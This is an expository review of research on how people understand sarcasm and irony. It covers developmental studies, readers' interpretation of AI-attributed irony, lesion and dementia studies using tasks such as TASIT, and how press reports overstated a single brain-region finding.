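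Vocal and facial signals are often good enough for listeners to recognize irony. In *Paraverbal Expression of Verbal Irony*, 104 speakers said the same sentence, sometimes ironically and sometimes not. Judges could pick out the ironic speakers from their voices, did better from their faces, and did best with both. But Rivière, Klein and Champagne-Lavau (2018) found in *Using context and prosody in irony understanding* that people vary in how much they use prosody. Two people with the same score on a spoken test may therefore have reached it differently.

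In work with five- and six-year-olds, Hancock, Dunham and Purdy found that noticing that a remark is not literal and working out why the speaker made it are separate parts of understanding irony. A listener may need only a sneer to notice that a remark is not literal. But to know whether George is annoyed with her or just teasing, his friend may have to think about what he expected her to remember.

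### Vigilance about false information

Mazzarella and Pouscoulous accept that understanding irony is associated with passing second-order tasks, but they doubt the usual explanation. Both involve thoughts about thoughts, they say, but that doesn't explain how a hearer arrives at an ironic meaning. They build on a suggestion by Deirdre Wilson, who pointed out that a child doing a false-belief task has to work out what a character believes and also judge that the belief is false. That judgment is part of epistemic vigilance, the abilities that protect people from false information.

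A vigilant hearer considers whether a claim is believable and whether the speaker is competent and honest. These checks help distinguish irony from mistakes and lies, but children acquire them at different ages. The youngest tend to treat an ironic remark as a mistake. Vigilance about deception starts to emerge at around four, but for some years it leads children to mistake irony for lying, because a child who can spot a deliberate falsehood finds it easier to suppose that the speaker is lying than that she wants the falsehood noticed. One study found that even nine-year-olds tended to call ironic remarks lies and that children did not reliably tell the two apart until 13. Sullivan and colleagues cite other work that puts the change between five and eight, so the age evidently depends on the test.

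On this account, second-order vigilance, the ability to judge how well someone else checks information, is the ability that develops late. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous give the example of Giulio, who keeps repeating nonsense from a tabloid and defends it when challenged. His friend Diana learns to distrust what he says about the news, because she has seen that he doesn't check it. To understand Nausicaa's remark about the lunch, Richard must similarly judge how she weighed Diana's recommendation.

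If this is right, a sarcasm test may measure something other than second-order inference. Richard needs to judge what Nausicaa thinks of Diana's opinion, which is a thought about a thought, but he doesn't need to consider what Nausicaa believes he knows. The proposal might also explain why children understand metaphors earlier, since a metaphor need not reject anyone's opinion. But Mazzarella and Pouscoulous acknowledge that psychologists had not yet studied second-order vigilance, so there was no evidence that it predicts understanding of irony better than a false-belief task does.

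This kind of vigilance is also not always enough to tell irony from a lie. Nausicaa might tell Diana that the food was succulent to be polite, or to mock Diana's taste. In both cases, Nausicaa thinks the food was bad and knows that Diana liked it. The only difference is whether she wants Diana to notice that she is insincere. Diana has to infer that intention, perhaps from Nausicaa's face, and this is still second-order inference.

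### When readers think the speaker is a machine

People's interpretation of a remark also depends on whether they think its author could have intended anything by it. For *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, Rao, Wu and Cai (2025) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 59 Mandarin speakers as they read short exchanges. In one, a man says he ate fried chicken all day and gets the reply, "You ate so healthily!" In the literal version, he says he ate salad. The experimenters wrote all the replies, but they told 30 readers that a person had produced them and the other 29 that an AI companion had.

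Afterwards the readers went through the exchanges again and explained the replies that did not fit.

| Explanation of the mismatched reply | Reply attributed to a person | Reply attributed to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Irony | 842 (about 70%) | 634 (about 55%) |
| Misunderstanding | 177 (about 15%) | 455 (about 39%) |
| Politeness | 102 (about 9%) | 40 (about 3%) |

Readers took many of the replies attributed to the machine as errors. A rule that treats praise for something bad as sarcasm would have given the same result for both supposed authors. Once readers had decided that a reply was ironic, though, its supposed author made no detectable difference to whether they called it sarcastic or humorous.

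The brain recordings changed as well. Ironic replies produced a larger positive voltage than literal ones about 200 milliseconds after the key word, and again from 450 to 900 milliseconds, when researchers associate the response with reinterpreting a remark. Both differences were smaller for the AI than for a person. The later one was 0.35 microvolts for the AI and 0.62 for a person. A response linked to surprise, which occurred between these two, was about the same for the AI and the person. Rao and colleagues conclude that people adopt only a "partial intentional stance" towards an AI, meaning they are less ready to explain its words by beliefs and aims.

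The readers' answers support that conclusion better than the voltages do. The averages for the AI included many replies that readers later attributed to misunderstanding, so the weaker response may partly reflect fewer ironic readings rather than less effort on each one. Rao and colleagues also found that the later response to the AI's irony was smaller in readers who considered AI more sincere and trustworthy. They attribute this to easier processing, but elsewhere they treat a smaller response as a sign that readers were attributing less intention. The size of the response can't distinguish these two explanations.

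Readers' views of an author clearly affect how they interpret irony, but this is not evidence of second-order inference. To choose between irony and misunderstanding, a reader has to decide whether the author understood that fried chicken is unhealthy, which is a first-order question. Readers may not have considered even that question, because they could have relied on a general expectation that machines get things wrong, much as people expect jokes from a comedian.

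### Remarks that do require it

Understanding a sarcastic remark requires second-order inference when the hearer has to rule out a lie and nothing else in the situation rules it out. An item that offers only "sincere" and "sarcastic" as answers does not test this inference, since a reader can choose between them by comparing the words with the facts. If "mistaken" is also an option, the reader has to consider what the speaker believes, but still not what she thinks the hearer believes.

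Sullivan and colleagues' story about Frank comes close to what is needed, because only what Frank knows differs between the two versions. The grandfather has seen the dishes in both, so a reader can't answer from the grandfather's knowledge alone. A written version would also have to avoid phrases that people mostly use sarcastically.

A stricter item would leave out the reminder about what Frank knew, so that listeners had to infer it. Different stories would also convey this knowledge in different ways, because if the speaker always watches the hearer discover the truth, a reader can learn to look for that scene. In one story, the speaker might hear the discovery through a wall, and in another she might read about it in a message that the hearer doesn't know she has seen.

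Each lie also needs to be scored together with its matching joke. The groups in Sullivan and colleagues' study averaged between 2.1 and 2.4 correct answers out of four mostly by calling every remark a lie, and those scores could be mistaken for partial understanding.

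## Sarcasm after damage to the prefrontal cortex

The patients who confused lies with jokes in Winner and colleagues' study had damage to the right hemisphere. Most strokes there affect the middle cerebral artery. McDonald (2000) notes in *Exploring the Cognitive Basis of Right-Hemisphere Pragmatic Language Disorders* that this artery supplies both frontal areas and areas further back. It is therefore often hard to know which damaged area causes a patient's difficulty.

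Shamay-Tsoory, Tomer and Aharon-Peretz (2005), in *The neuroanatomical basis of understanding sarcasm and its relationship to social cognition*, studied 25 patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes behind the forehead. They compared these patients with 16 whose damage was further back and with 17 healthy controls. Everyone did a sarcasm task and tests of theory of mind and of identifying emotions.

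The sarcasm task used short stories, with separate questions about the facts and about the speaker's attitude. Suppose a man sits down to rest as soon as he gets to work, and his boss tells him not to work too hard. The factual question would be whether the man was working hard, and the attitude question would be whether the boss thought he was. Someone who gets only the factual question right has followed the story but missed the sarcasm.

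The prefrontal patients did badly on the sarcasm task, while the patients with posterior damage and the healthy controls had no difficulty. So brain damage in general does not explain the failures. Among the prefrontal patients, those with damage to the right ventromedial area (the lower, inner part of the right frontal lobe) did worst. This result is less certain, because dividing 25 patients by side and region leaves only a few in each group.

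Prefrontal damage was also associated with poor theory of mind, and right-hemisphere damage with trouble identifying emotions. Both abilities were related to understanding sarcasm. Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues concluded that the right frontal lobe combines them, which lets a listener work out what a speaker thinks and feels.

This kind of attitude question requires only a first-order inference about what the boss believes. A listener could even answer correctly by assuming that the boss sees whatever the story describes. The prefrontal patients' failures therefore show that they had lost something needed for sarcasm, but not that it was second-order inference.

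### The proposed network

Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues proposed that the brain processes sarcasm in three stages. First, language areas in the left hemisphere interpret the literal meaning, which in the example is that the man should take care not to overdo it. The frontal lobes and the right hemisphere then process the social and emotional context, including that the man is sitting down and that bosses dislike this, and detect the clash with the literal meaning. Finally, the right ventromedial area combines the literal meaning with this knowledge of people and situations, and the listener concludes that the boss is annoyed.

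The lesion results are mostly evidence about the last stage, since damage to the area linked to that stage had the worst effects. They provide little evidence about the order of the stages, because a lesion can show that an area matters but not when it is active. They also don't show that combining information is a separate process. A patient who is poor at judging both beliefs and feelings may misunderstand sarcasm for either reason or both, even if no part of the brain specialises in combining the two.

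The proposal usefully predicts two kinds of mistake. A patient who doesn't detect the clash should take the remark literally. One who detects it but can't combine it with what he knows about the speaker should realise that she doesn't mean what she says, but still misunderstand what she means.

### Where the claim about tone comes from

Popular summaries of this research often state that people with prefrontal damage have difficulty with non-verbal aspects of language, such as tone. This claim comes from a comment by Richard Delmonico, a neuropsychologist at the University of California, Davis, in *New Scientist*'s May 2005 report on the 2005 study. Delmonico had not worked on the study, and the claim was not one of its results.

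He may be right about some patients. But to show it, researchers would have to play the same remarks in a sarcastic voice and a neutral one, and find that the sarcastic voice helps prefrontal patients less than it helps other people. The abstract of the 2005 study reports no such comparison. Reading the stories aloud only in a sarcastic voice would not have been enough, because a patient who failed might have misheard the voice or misjudged the situation.

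The results for emotions don't support the claim either. Trouble identifying emotions was associated with damage to the right hemisphere, whereas prefrontal damage was associated with a deficit in theory of mind.

A later study did test tone directly. According to Discover, 24 people with white-matter damage after a stroke had to judge from the speaker's voice whether remarks such as "This looks like a safe boat!" were sincere. Those who did worse had damage to the right sagittal stratum, a bundle of fibres well behind the prefrontal cortex.

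### Mistakes after a head injury

Closed head injuries, in which a blow damages the brain without piercing the skull, often leave people with intact basic language but poor social communication. In 1996, McDonald and Pearce gave people with such injuries pairs of remarks that made sense only if the first was sarcastic. In one pair, Mark says "What a great football game" and Wayne replies that he is sorry he made Mark come. Wayne has no reason to apologise unless Mark is complaining. The patients answered yes-or-no questions, and in all the errors that McDonald and Pearce described, they had taken the sarcastic remark literally.

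That looks like a failure to detect the clash. The psychologist Raymond Gibbs objected in 2002 that the materials had produced this result. Nothing about Mark's remark suggests sarcasm until Wayne replies, so a patient who doesn't revise his first impression will take it literally. Patients also had no way to show that they had noticed something odd but misunderstood it.

Channon and colleagues (2005), in *Social cognition after head injury*, gave patients a better chance to show this. They used longer stories, left the text in view to reduce the load on memory, and asked people to explain each remark in their own words. The head-injured group did worse than controls, especially on sarcastic remarks, but they seldom took these literally. In one story, a woman comments sarcastically on a disappointing play. A few patients thought she had enjoyed it, but a more typical mistake was "She was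 being polite to her friend because her friend liked it."

This patient mistook the sarcasm for a white lie, understanding that the woman disliked the play but not what she wanted her friend to think. In another story, about a girl who wants to watch a horror film, one patient explained the girl's sarcastic remark as a joke with her mother. Errors like these fit a failure late in the proposed network better than a failure to detect the clash.

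Channon and colleagues also compared direct sarcasm with indirect sarcasm. If a man burns the toast and asks whether he is a good cook, "The best cook in the world!" is direct, because he only has to reverse it. "I'll hire you in my restaurant" is indirect, because he also has to remember that restaurants need good cooks. Young children find indirect sarcasm harder to appreciate, but the head-injured adults had about equal trouble with both kinds. Their errors also differed from those of children, who mostly choose the literal meaning when given a choice of meanings.

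The same people also took a test of theory of mind, in which they explained why characters in other stories acted as they did. In one story, a woman takes a second helping of a meal that her boyfriend has burned, and one wrong explanation was that she likes burnt food. Scores on this test correlated with scores on sarcasm, but scores on explaining physical events did not. The patients also knew less about when people normally use sarcasm, for instance that it is more common with friends than in formal settings, but this knowledge didn't predict how well they understood sarcasm.

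The correlation supports a link with theory of mind, although both tasks required patients to put a character's motives into words. When the patients could choose from a list of meanings instead, they did almost as well as the controls. They may have understood the remarks but explained them poorly, or seeing the right answer may have saved them from having to infer it. McDonald mentions a similar result from 1990, in which people with right-hemisphere damage could recognise sarcasm when given a choice of answers but had trouble using the relationship between two speakers to work out what one of them meant.

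Head injuries are poor evidence about which damaged area is responsible, because they can tear nerve fibres all over the brain. Channon and colleagues assumed that frontal damage was mainly responsible, since such injuries typically harm the lower and outer frontal lobes wherever the blow lands, but they couldn't rule out damage elsewhere. Comparing locations requires patients with more limited lesions, so in *Interpretation of mentalistic actions and sarcastic remarks* (2007), Channon's group used similar stories with patients who had either frontal or posterior lesions.

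### Left and right

If right frontal damage is what impairs the understanding of sarcasm, damage to the left hemisphere should matter much less, except where it affects language. *Differential Effects of Right- and Left-Hemisphere Damage on Understanding Sarcasm and Metaphor* (Giora, Zaidel and colleagues, 2000) tested this with 27 people who had had a right-hemisphere stroke, 31 who had had a left-hemisphere stroke, and 21 healthy controls.

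In one story, a lawyer called Anne, who hates her colleague Roger, is at the courthouse while he botches a simple case. She tells another lawyer that Roger handled it well. Listeners decided whether she was being sarcastic, lying, making a mistake or telling the truth. Five stories involved sarcasm and one involved a sincere remark, and a recorded voice read all the sarcastic ones in a sarcastic tone.

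On the five sarcastic stories, the healthy listeners averaged 4.7 correct answers, the right-hemisphere patients 1.48, and the left-hemisphere patients 1.46. Guessing would give 1.25, so both patient groups were close to chance.

The left- and right-hemisphere groups differed only after a statistical correction for language problems, which affected 29 of the 31 left-hemisphere patients. Among the patients with language scores, the corrected averages were 2.37 for left-hemisphere damage and 1.22 for right-hemisphere damage. Giora and colleagues took this as evidence that the right hemisphere has a special role in sarcasm. But the corrected left-hemisphere average is an estimate of how those patients would have done if their language had been better, and such estimates are uncertain when the problem being corrected is much more common in one group.

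Patients with larger lesions in two frontal areas of the left hemisphere understood sarcasm less well (a correlation of −0.57 in 19 patients). In the right hemisphere, lesion size made no reliable difference, either at the front or further back. Giora and colleagues suggest that the left frontal result may partly reflect the need to follow a spoken story, which would place the effect at the first stage of the network.

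These results are compatible with the right ventromedial finding. Giora and colleagues measured lesions only in areas around the deep groove on the side of the brain, whereas the ventromedial area is on the brain's inner and lower surfaces. Almost all their right-hemisphere patients had had strokes of the middle cerebral artery, but a different artery supplies most of the inner surface of the frontal lobes. However, their study is evidence against a simple division in which the left hemisphere handles literal language and the right handles sarcasm.

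The wrong answers depended on whether listeners had followed the stories:

| Answer chosen for a sarcastic remark | Listeners who answered the factual questions correctly | Listeners who answered them wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | 50.9% | 18.1% |
| Lie | 29.9% | 19.1% |
| Mistake | 7.5% | 21.5% |
| Truth | 11.6% | 41.2% |

Giora and colleagues argue that patients who chose "lie" must have had a theory of mind, because they could tell that the speaker had some intention. Their argument holds for first-order inference, but these patients may have lost the second-order inference that would have ruled out a lie. The story isn't a clean test of that second-order inference, because it leaves out whether the other lawyer saw the trial. Anne's tone of voice may be the best evidence that she isn't lying.

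The patients also tried to identify the emotion in eight spoken sentences. The two groups did about equally well, and the right-hemisphere group still did worse on sarcasm after adjusting for these scores. Before the correction for language problems, left-hemisphere patients who were good at hearing emotions understood sarcasm better than those who weren't, but there was no such difference among the right-hemisphere patients. Perhaps some patients with language problems relied on tone of voice instead, but the pattern was no longer reliable after the correction.

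There were five sarcastic stories and only one sincere one, so a listener who called every story sarcastic would have got all five sarcastic ones right. Giora and colleagues acknowledge that this imbalance may have influenced the answers, either by encouraging people to choose "sarcastic" or by making them doubt that so many stories could have the same answer.

Patients with right-hemisphere damage did well on another kind of non-literal language, explaining four stock metaphors, including "broken heart", nearly as well as healthy controls. Patients with left-hemisphere damage did worse. Giora and colleagues attribute this to familiarity. People know the meaning of "broken heart" and can retrieve it directly, but they have to revise the usual meaning of "handled that case well" to fit the story. If the right hemisphere is important for revising interpretations, damage there could impair sarcasm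 without specific damage to theory of mind.

Frontal damage could also impair the understanding of sarcasm by weakening executive functions, the skills people use to plan, switch between tasks and suppress a habitual response. Someone who can't suppress the literal meaning may never reach the sarcastic one. Some studies of head injury have found that people who do badly on card sorting and other tests of these skills also understand sarcasm less well.

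McDonald looked for this link in 18 people with right-hemisphere strokes. Their ability to tell a story and to make and understand indirect requests generally correlated with their scores on visual and spatial tasks, but not with their executive scores. She didn't test sarcasm, so this is only indirect evidence against an executive explanation. Her other test pointed toward an executive explanation. The patients were told that apes can jump through trees and that porcupines are apes, and they had trouble setting aside the absurdity to conclude that porcupines can jump through trees. McDonald had expected this from people with executive problems. In a review, *Neuropsychological studies of sarcasm*, McDonald (2000) concluded that people with right-hemisphere damage have trouble with information about the speaker's emotions, intentions and beliefs.

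### Patient G.T.

Most of this research assumes that the frontal lobes are important for theory of mind. Brain-imaging studies had repeatedly found activity in their inner surfaces when healthy people thought about other people's minds, but this does not prove that the task depends on those areas. Bird, Castelli and colleagues tested whether it does in a patient who had lost much of this tissue (*The impact of extensive medial frontal lobe damage on 'Theory of Mind'*, 2004).

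G.T., a 62-year-old retired teacher, had a stroke that affected the arteries supplying the inner surfaces of both frontal lobes. Bird and colleagues knew of only 13 earlier cases of this kind. The damage included many of the areas from the imaging studies and extended down to the orbitofrontal region above the eyes, so it probably included at least part of the right ventromedial area.

Her language was largely intact and her overall intelligence was average, but she had serious problems with memory and planning. She sometimes cooked for children who had left home long before. On a test that required her to divide her time among six tasks, she attempted only two because she couldn't stop naming pictures.

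She nevertheless did well on tests of theory of mind. She put every picture story in the right order, including those that depended on what a character was thinking. She also got full marks on stories about double bluffs, mistakes, persuasion and white lies, which people with right-hemisphere strokes or Asperger syndrome often do badly on. These subjects are closely related to sarcasm, but none of the stories included sarcasm itself.

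G.T.'s results were less clear when the stories involved embarrassment. In one, a shopper wheels a full trolley into a checkout lane for ten items or fewer, and the cashier points to the sign. G.T. argued that the shopper had made an honest mistake and so wouldn't be embarrassed. G.T. expected embarrassment in 10 of 14 such accidents, compared with an average of 13.3 among controls. She also detected eight of ten tactless remarks, compared with 9.5 for controls, but this difference was not statistically reliable. With one patient and small control groups, though, the study could easily have missed a mild impairment.

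Bird and colleagues concluded that the areas G.T. had lost are not necessary for theory of mind. They considered the earlier patient studies weaker evidence, partly because many of those patients had head injuries, which can cause damage that scans miss. Those studies also disagreed about which location of damage mattered. In one, 31 people with damage to one frontal lobe had trouble with both first- and second-order theory-of-mind tasks, whichever side was damaged. In an earlier study by Shamay-Tsoory's group, 12 patients with ventromedial damage missed more tactless remarks than healthy people did, but not reliably more than seven patients with damage to the upper, outer part of the frontal lobes.

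In an abstract for the *First Brazilian Symposium of Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration* (2007), the neurologist Benito Damasceno wrote that several of his patients with frontotemporal dementia or damage to both frontal lobes had also performed normally on theory-of-mind tasks. He suggested that theory of mind may depend on a network so widespread that the surviving parts are enough, that patients may recover the ability after the damage, or that the tasks may not measure what researchers think they do.

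G.T.'s theory of mind may have recovered before Bird and colleagues first tested it, about three months after her stroke. But her memory and planning were still poor then, so theory of mind would have had to recover much faster than they did. She could also keep most of the stories in front of her during the tasks and take her time answering. A person can work out a white lie this way and still fail to follow a conversation, where a sarcastic remark lasts only a second or two.

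G.T.'s case is also less of a problem for Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues than it first appears, because they tie sarcasm to feelings as well as beliefs, and G.T.'s weakest answers were about feelings. Someone like her might correctly say that the boss knows the man is resting but not realise that the boss is annoyed.

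## Reading sarcasm from voice and face, and the parahippocampal finding

A boss who tells a resting employee not to work too hard probably sounds annoyed. A listener who hears the annoyance can recognise the sarcasm without thinking about what bosses dislike. To test whether brain damage can impair this ability, researchers need remarks whose sarcasm shows only in the speaker's voice and face.

In 2003, McDonald and her colleagues published The Awareness of Social Inference Test (TASIT), which includes such remarks. Viewers watch short videos of actors in conversation, then accept or reject statements about what one character is doing, saying, thinking and feeling.

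### One script, two performances

In TASIT's sincere scenes, the speaker means what he says. *Exploring sarcasm detection in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis using ecologically valid measures* (Staios, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) reprints a script in which Ruth asks Gary whether her sister can come to the mountains with them. "You know how I feel about your sister," he answers, and suggests inviting more of the family. If he said the same words with a sneer, they would mean that he can't stand her.

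The "simple sarcasm" scenes use the same dialogue as the sincere scenes, as *Trajectories of Cognitive Impairment in Adults Bearing Vascular Risk Factors* explains, so viewers have to recognise the sarcasm mainly from voice and face. Viewers who miss these cues will take the scene as sincere.

In the "paradoxical" scenes, the conversation makes no sense unless someone is being sarcastic. Michael complains that he could hardly lift the report Ruth wrote, and she replies, "Yes, just a few brief notes." A viewer who can't read her voice can still tell from Michael's complaint that she doesn't mean it.

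A patient who fails the simple scenes but passes the paradoxical ones probably has trouble reading voices and faces. One who fails both may have broader trouble understanding insincere remarks, or may have lost track of the conversation.

Neither kind of scene requires second-order inference. A viewer who has learned that a drawling, heavily stressed voice means sarcasm could use that cue to pass the simple scenes. For the paradoxical scenes, the viewer could use a rule that a reply is sarcastic if it contradicts what everyone can see. Some questions ask how a character wanted someone else to feel, but a viewer who has decided the remark was sarcastic can answer these by knowing how sarcastic speakers usually want others to feel. TASIT is therefore a better test of which cues people can use than of whether they infer intentions. A language model that reads only the transcript of a simple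 scene can neither use the cues nor infer the intention, because the sincere version has the same transcript.

### Semantic dementia

In *Detecting sarcasm from paralinguistic cues* (2009), Rankin, Salazar and colleagues gave this part of TASIT to 77 people with degenerative brain diseases and 13 healthy older people. Of the patients, 27 had Alzheimer's disease and 20 had frontotemporal dementia, which often begins with changes in behaviour and personality. Another 11 had semantic dementia, which gradually erodes knowledge of words, objects and concepts. The other 19 had rarer conditions: progressive supranuclear palsy (nine), corticobasal degeneration (six) and progressive non-fluent aphasia (four).

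All the groups interpreted the sincere scenes normally, and only the group with semantic dementia did badly on simple sarcasm.

The sincere scenes show that the patients could follow the videos and answer questions about them, but these scenes are easier than the sarcastic ones because a viewer who takes every remark at face value will get them right. The patients who failed on sarcasm had better working memory, for both words and visual layouts, than those who understood it, so they probably didn't fail because they forgot the start of a scene. They were worse at recognising emotions in moving displays and had more psychiatric symptoms.

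It seems odd that a disease that damages word knowledge should impair people's understanding of scenes that depend on voice and face. Rankin told the *New York Times* that she would have expected people who were losing language to pay close attention to paralinguistic cues.

The disease may damage areas that process voices and faces as well as areas that store the meanings of words. Or the patients may have lost the concept of sarcasm along with many other concepts. Someone who had lost it might hear that Gary's voice was odd and have no idea why. On the radio programme Science Update, Rankin discussed other research with Tal Shany-Ur, in which patients with damage to the left temporal lobe failed to detect sarcasm and deception. She described knowing what sarcasm is as something people learn.

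A broader loss of theory of mind could also be responsible. *Theory of mind impairments in patients with semantic dementia* reports that patients with this disease did badly on objective tests of reasoning about both thoughts and feelings. A low score on simple sarcasm therefore does not prove that a patient has trouble with tone. Researchers could test for that separately by playing patients two readings of the same line and asking whether the readings sound different, before asking what the speaker means.

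Rankin and colleagues also compared the sarcasm scores with brain scans. People who understood sarcasm less well tended to have less tissue in the posterior parahippocampal region on both sides of the brain. This region is on the underside of the temporal lobe and is better known for its role in memory and in recognising places. They also tended to have less tissue in both temporal poles, at the front tips of the temporal lobes, and in the right medial frontal pole, on the inner surface of the brain behind the forehead.

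They suggest that these areas have different roles. The parahippocampal region may detect that a way of speaking is abnormal. The temporal poles and the right medial frontal pole then help a viewer recognise that the situation is one for sarcasm and that the speaker intends something at odds with his words. If Gary sneered, the parahippocampal region would detect that his voice was wrong for a man talking about someone he liked, and the other areas would help a viewer conclude that he disliked her.

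Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues had proposed a similar arrangement after their 2005 lesion study, with some areas detecting a clash and another working out what it meant. Both groups' evidence is limited because a link between an area and poor scores doesn't show what the area does. A viewer who doesn't notice Gary's tone of voice may give the same wrong answers as one who notices it but can't interpret it.

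Brain imaging of healthy people supports a role for the interpreting areas more than for the parahippocampal region. *Neural integration of affective prosodic and semantic cues* summarises the few experiments in which people listened to irony rather than reading it. The active areas included the medial prefrontal cortex and, in one experiment, the temporal pole, but the summary doesn't mention the parahippocampal region. The paper also concludes that researchers still don't know how the brain combines the meaning of the words with the tone of voice.

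### How one gyrus got the credit

Popular summaries often say that MRI scans have located the perception of sarcasm in the right parahippocampal gyrus, a ridge on the surface of the brain. This claim appeared before the paper was published. Rankin and her colleagues presented their results at a conference in Chicago in 2008, and Dan Hurley reported on them in the *New York Times* on 3 June that year. He wrote that Rankin had used MRI to find the place where the ability to detect sarcasm "resides".

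A blog post from the same day, *Oh, great. Now we know what the right parahippocampal gyrus does* (2008), reprints the conference abstract beside passages from the article. The abstract listed six areas, and the list changed again before publication:

| | Conference abstract, 2008 | Published paper, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 91 | 90 |
| Temporal lobes | Right parahippocampal gyrus, right fusiform gyrus, right superior temporal sulcus | Both posterior parahippocampal regions, both temporal poles |
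| Frontal lobes | Right superior frontal gyrus | Right medial frontal pole |
| Deep structures | Right caudate, left globus pallidus | None |

Rankin was partly responsible for the newspaper's focus on one area, because she told Hurley that the right parahippocampal gyrus "perceives social context as well" as visual context. But the abstract did not single it out, and the published paper reported the correlation on both sides of the brain and stated only that the region "may be involved".

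Boing Boing (2008) repeated Rankin's remark the next day and described the study as a search for where our appreciation of sarcasm lies. Some bloggers objected at once. Mind Hacks' *Multiple sarcasm* pointed out that the areas in the abstract were spread across the frontal lobe, the temporal lobe and the basal ganglia. It compared the newspaper's claim to deciding that fun "resides" in one part of a city because people enjoyed themselves less after the cinema burnt down. It also questioned the newspaper's report that a link with the right hemisphere had surprised Rankin, because researchers had known for almost 30 years that damage there could impair the recognition of emotion in speech.

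The only difference between the two samples was one fewer person with Alzheimer's disease, which is unlikely to explain such a different list of areas. Rankin and colleagues may also have changed their analysis. Either way, the exact locations seem to depend on details of the method.

The method, voxel-based morphometry, divides each brain scan into tiny cubes and tests, for each cube, whether people with less tissue there also scored worse. The results are hard to interpret because a degenerative disease shrinks many areas together. Suppose semantic dementia damages both the temporal poles and the parahippocampal region, but only the temporal poles matter for sarcasm. Patients with more advanced disease will have less tissue in both places and lower scores, so the amount of tissue in either place will correlate with the scores.

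This is a particular concern here because the 11 people with semantic dementia were the only group that did badly. According to the conference abstract, the researchers adjusted for age, sex, skull volume and scores on the sincere scenes, but it doesn't list diagnosis. The areas that correlated with sarcasm may therefore partly be the areas that semantic dementia damages. Also, an area that none of these diseases affects could not show a correlation, however important it was for sarcasm.

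Downey, Mahoney and colleagues (2015), in *White matter tract signatures of impaired social cognition in frontotemporal lobar degeneration*, did adjust for diagnosis, as well as for vocabulary and a test of executive function. They studied 29 people with the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia and 15 with semantic dementia. Across both groups, people who understood sarcasm less well had less tissue in the right anterior temporal lobe and the orbitofrontal cortex. The parahippocampal gyrus appeared only in a comparison between the two diseases, and on the left side rather than the right.

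A viewer needs to remember what the characters have just said and make sense of the scene. The parahippocampal region could affect the score by helping with either, so even a reliable link between the region and the score would not show that this is where people detect sarcasm.

### Cues from the voice or from the words

If some patients have trouble only with voice and face, they should still understand sarcasm when the words give it away. Kosmidis, Aretouli and colleagues (2008) reported this pattern in *Studying Social Cognition in Patients with Schizophrenia and Patients with Frontotemporal Dementia*, which used videos of sincere, sarcastic and paradoxical remarks, and of lies. The patients with frontotemporal dementia did badly only when they had to detect sarcasm or lies from paralinguistic cues. They understood the paradoxical remarks, as well as sarcasm with extra verbal cues.

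The patients with schizophrenia understood the sincere remarks but did badly in every condition that involved theory of mind. Verbal cues did not remove this difficulty, so it evidently went beyond tone of voice.

The results for lies make it more plausible that patients with frontotemporal dementia have a problem with tone. A liar and a sarcastic speaker want different things from their hearers, but both may sound insincere, and a viewer who can't hear insincerity will miss both. The paradoxical scenes are less informative about what these patients could still do, because the patients may have inferred Ruth's intention when she talked about her "few brief notes", or they may just have noticed that her reply contradicted Michael's complaint.

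Kosmidis and colleagues suggest that the patients with frontotemporal dementia had lost these skills, while those with schizophrenia may never have learned them properly. The explanation for dementia is reasonable because the disease often begins in middle age, long after most people have learned to recognise sarcasm. But a single test can't show what either group could do before the illness.

Trouble with tone could in turn come from trouble recognising emotion. If a viewer can't tell that Gary feels disgust, nothing in a simple scene will seem to clash with his friendly words. In 2009 Kipps and colleagues gave TASIT to 26 people with the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia. Gainotti (2019), in *The Role of the Right Hemisphere in Emotional and Behavioral Disorders*, reports that their difficulties with sarcasm and emotion depended on the same circuit, made up of the lateral orbitofrontal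 cortex, insula, amygdala and temporal pole, particularly on the right.

If viewers recognise acted sarcasm partly by recognising contempt or irritation, damage to areas that process emotion would lower their sarcasm scores even if those areas had no special role in sarcasm. This could help to explain why sarcasm so often seems to depend on the right hemisphere. Gainotti reviewed 26 studies that tested whether the right hemisphere is dominant for emotion in people with frontotemporal diseases, and 25 supported the idea.

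Emotion can't be the whole explanation, however. Staios and colleagues gave TASIT to 30 healthy people and to 35 people without dementia who had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerve cells that control muscles. The patients named the emotions in the videos about as well as the healthy people did, and they understood the sincere scenes, but they did worse on both the simple and the paradoxical sarcasm. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for scores on a test of finding a rule and switching to a new one, on which the patients had also done worse.

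A person can therefore recognise anger or disgust on TASIT and still miss sarcasm. But openly acted anger may be easier to recognise than irritation behind friendly words, so the test could have missed a mild problem recognising emotion in these patients.

### Why the frontotemporal results differ

Rankin and colleagues' 20 patients with frontotemporal dementia understood simple sarcasm, which depends on the very cues that Kosmidis and colleagues' patients could not use. Downey and colleagues' patients failed on both kinds of sarcasm, including the paradoxical scenes that Kosmidis and colleagues' patients had understood. Their average scores were:

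| | Behavioural frontotemporal dementia | Semantic dementia | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sarcasm (out of 12) | 7.4 | 5 | 10 |
| Paradoxical sarcasm (out of 12) | 7 | 5.7 | 11 |
| Naming emotions (out of 14) | 7.1 | 5.8 | 11 |
| Vocabulary (out of 150) | 119 | 76 | 147 |

Guessing on the yes-or-no questions would give a score of about 6 on each kind of sarcasm, so the people with semantic dementia did no better than chance. They did better than chance at naming emotions, where guessing among seven options would give a score of about 2.

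The research groups probably disagree largely because they recruited different kinds of patients. "Frontotemporal dementia" can refer to the behavioural form alone, but Gainotti notes that the term also covers a temporal form often called semantic dementia. Rankin and colleagues counted semantic dementia separately. A patient group that mixed the two forms would do worse on simple sarcasm than Rankin's frontotemporal group did.

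People with the behavioural form also differ in which brain areas are damaged. In Downey and colleagues' behavioural group, the disease had affected both the frontal and anterior temporal lobes. Patients with less tissue in the anterior temporal lobes and orbitofrontal cortex tended to understand sarcasm less well. Patients whose temporal lobes were still mostly healthy would probably have done better. That would also fit Rankin and colleagues' results, since semantic dementia mainly affects the temporal lobes.

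The stage of the disease could explain the disagreement about paradoxical scenes. Downey and colleagues' behavioural group had had symptoms for nearly eight years on average and did badly on tests of memory, vocabulary and executive function. To understand Ruth's reply, a viewer has to remember Michael's complaint and notice the contradiction, which becomes harder as these abilities decline. Downey and colleagues adjusted the sarcasm comparisons for vocabulary, but their table doesn't include scores for the sincere scenes, so it doesn't show whether the patients also struggled when there was no sarcasm to detect.

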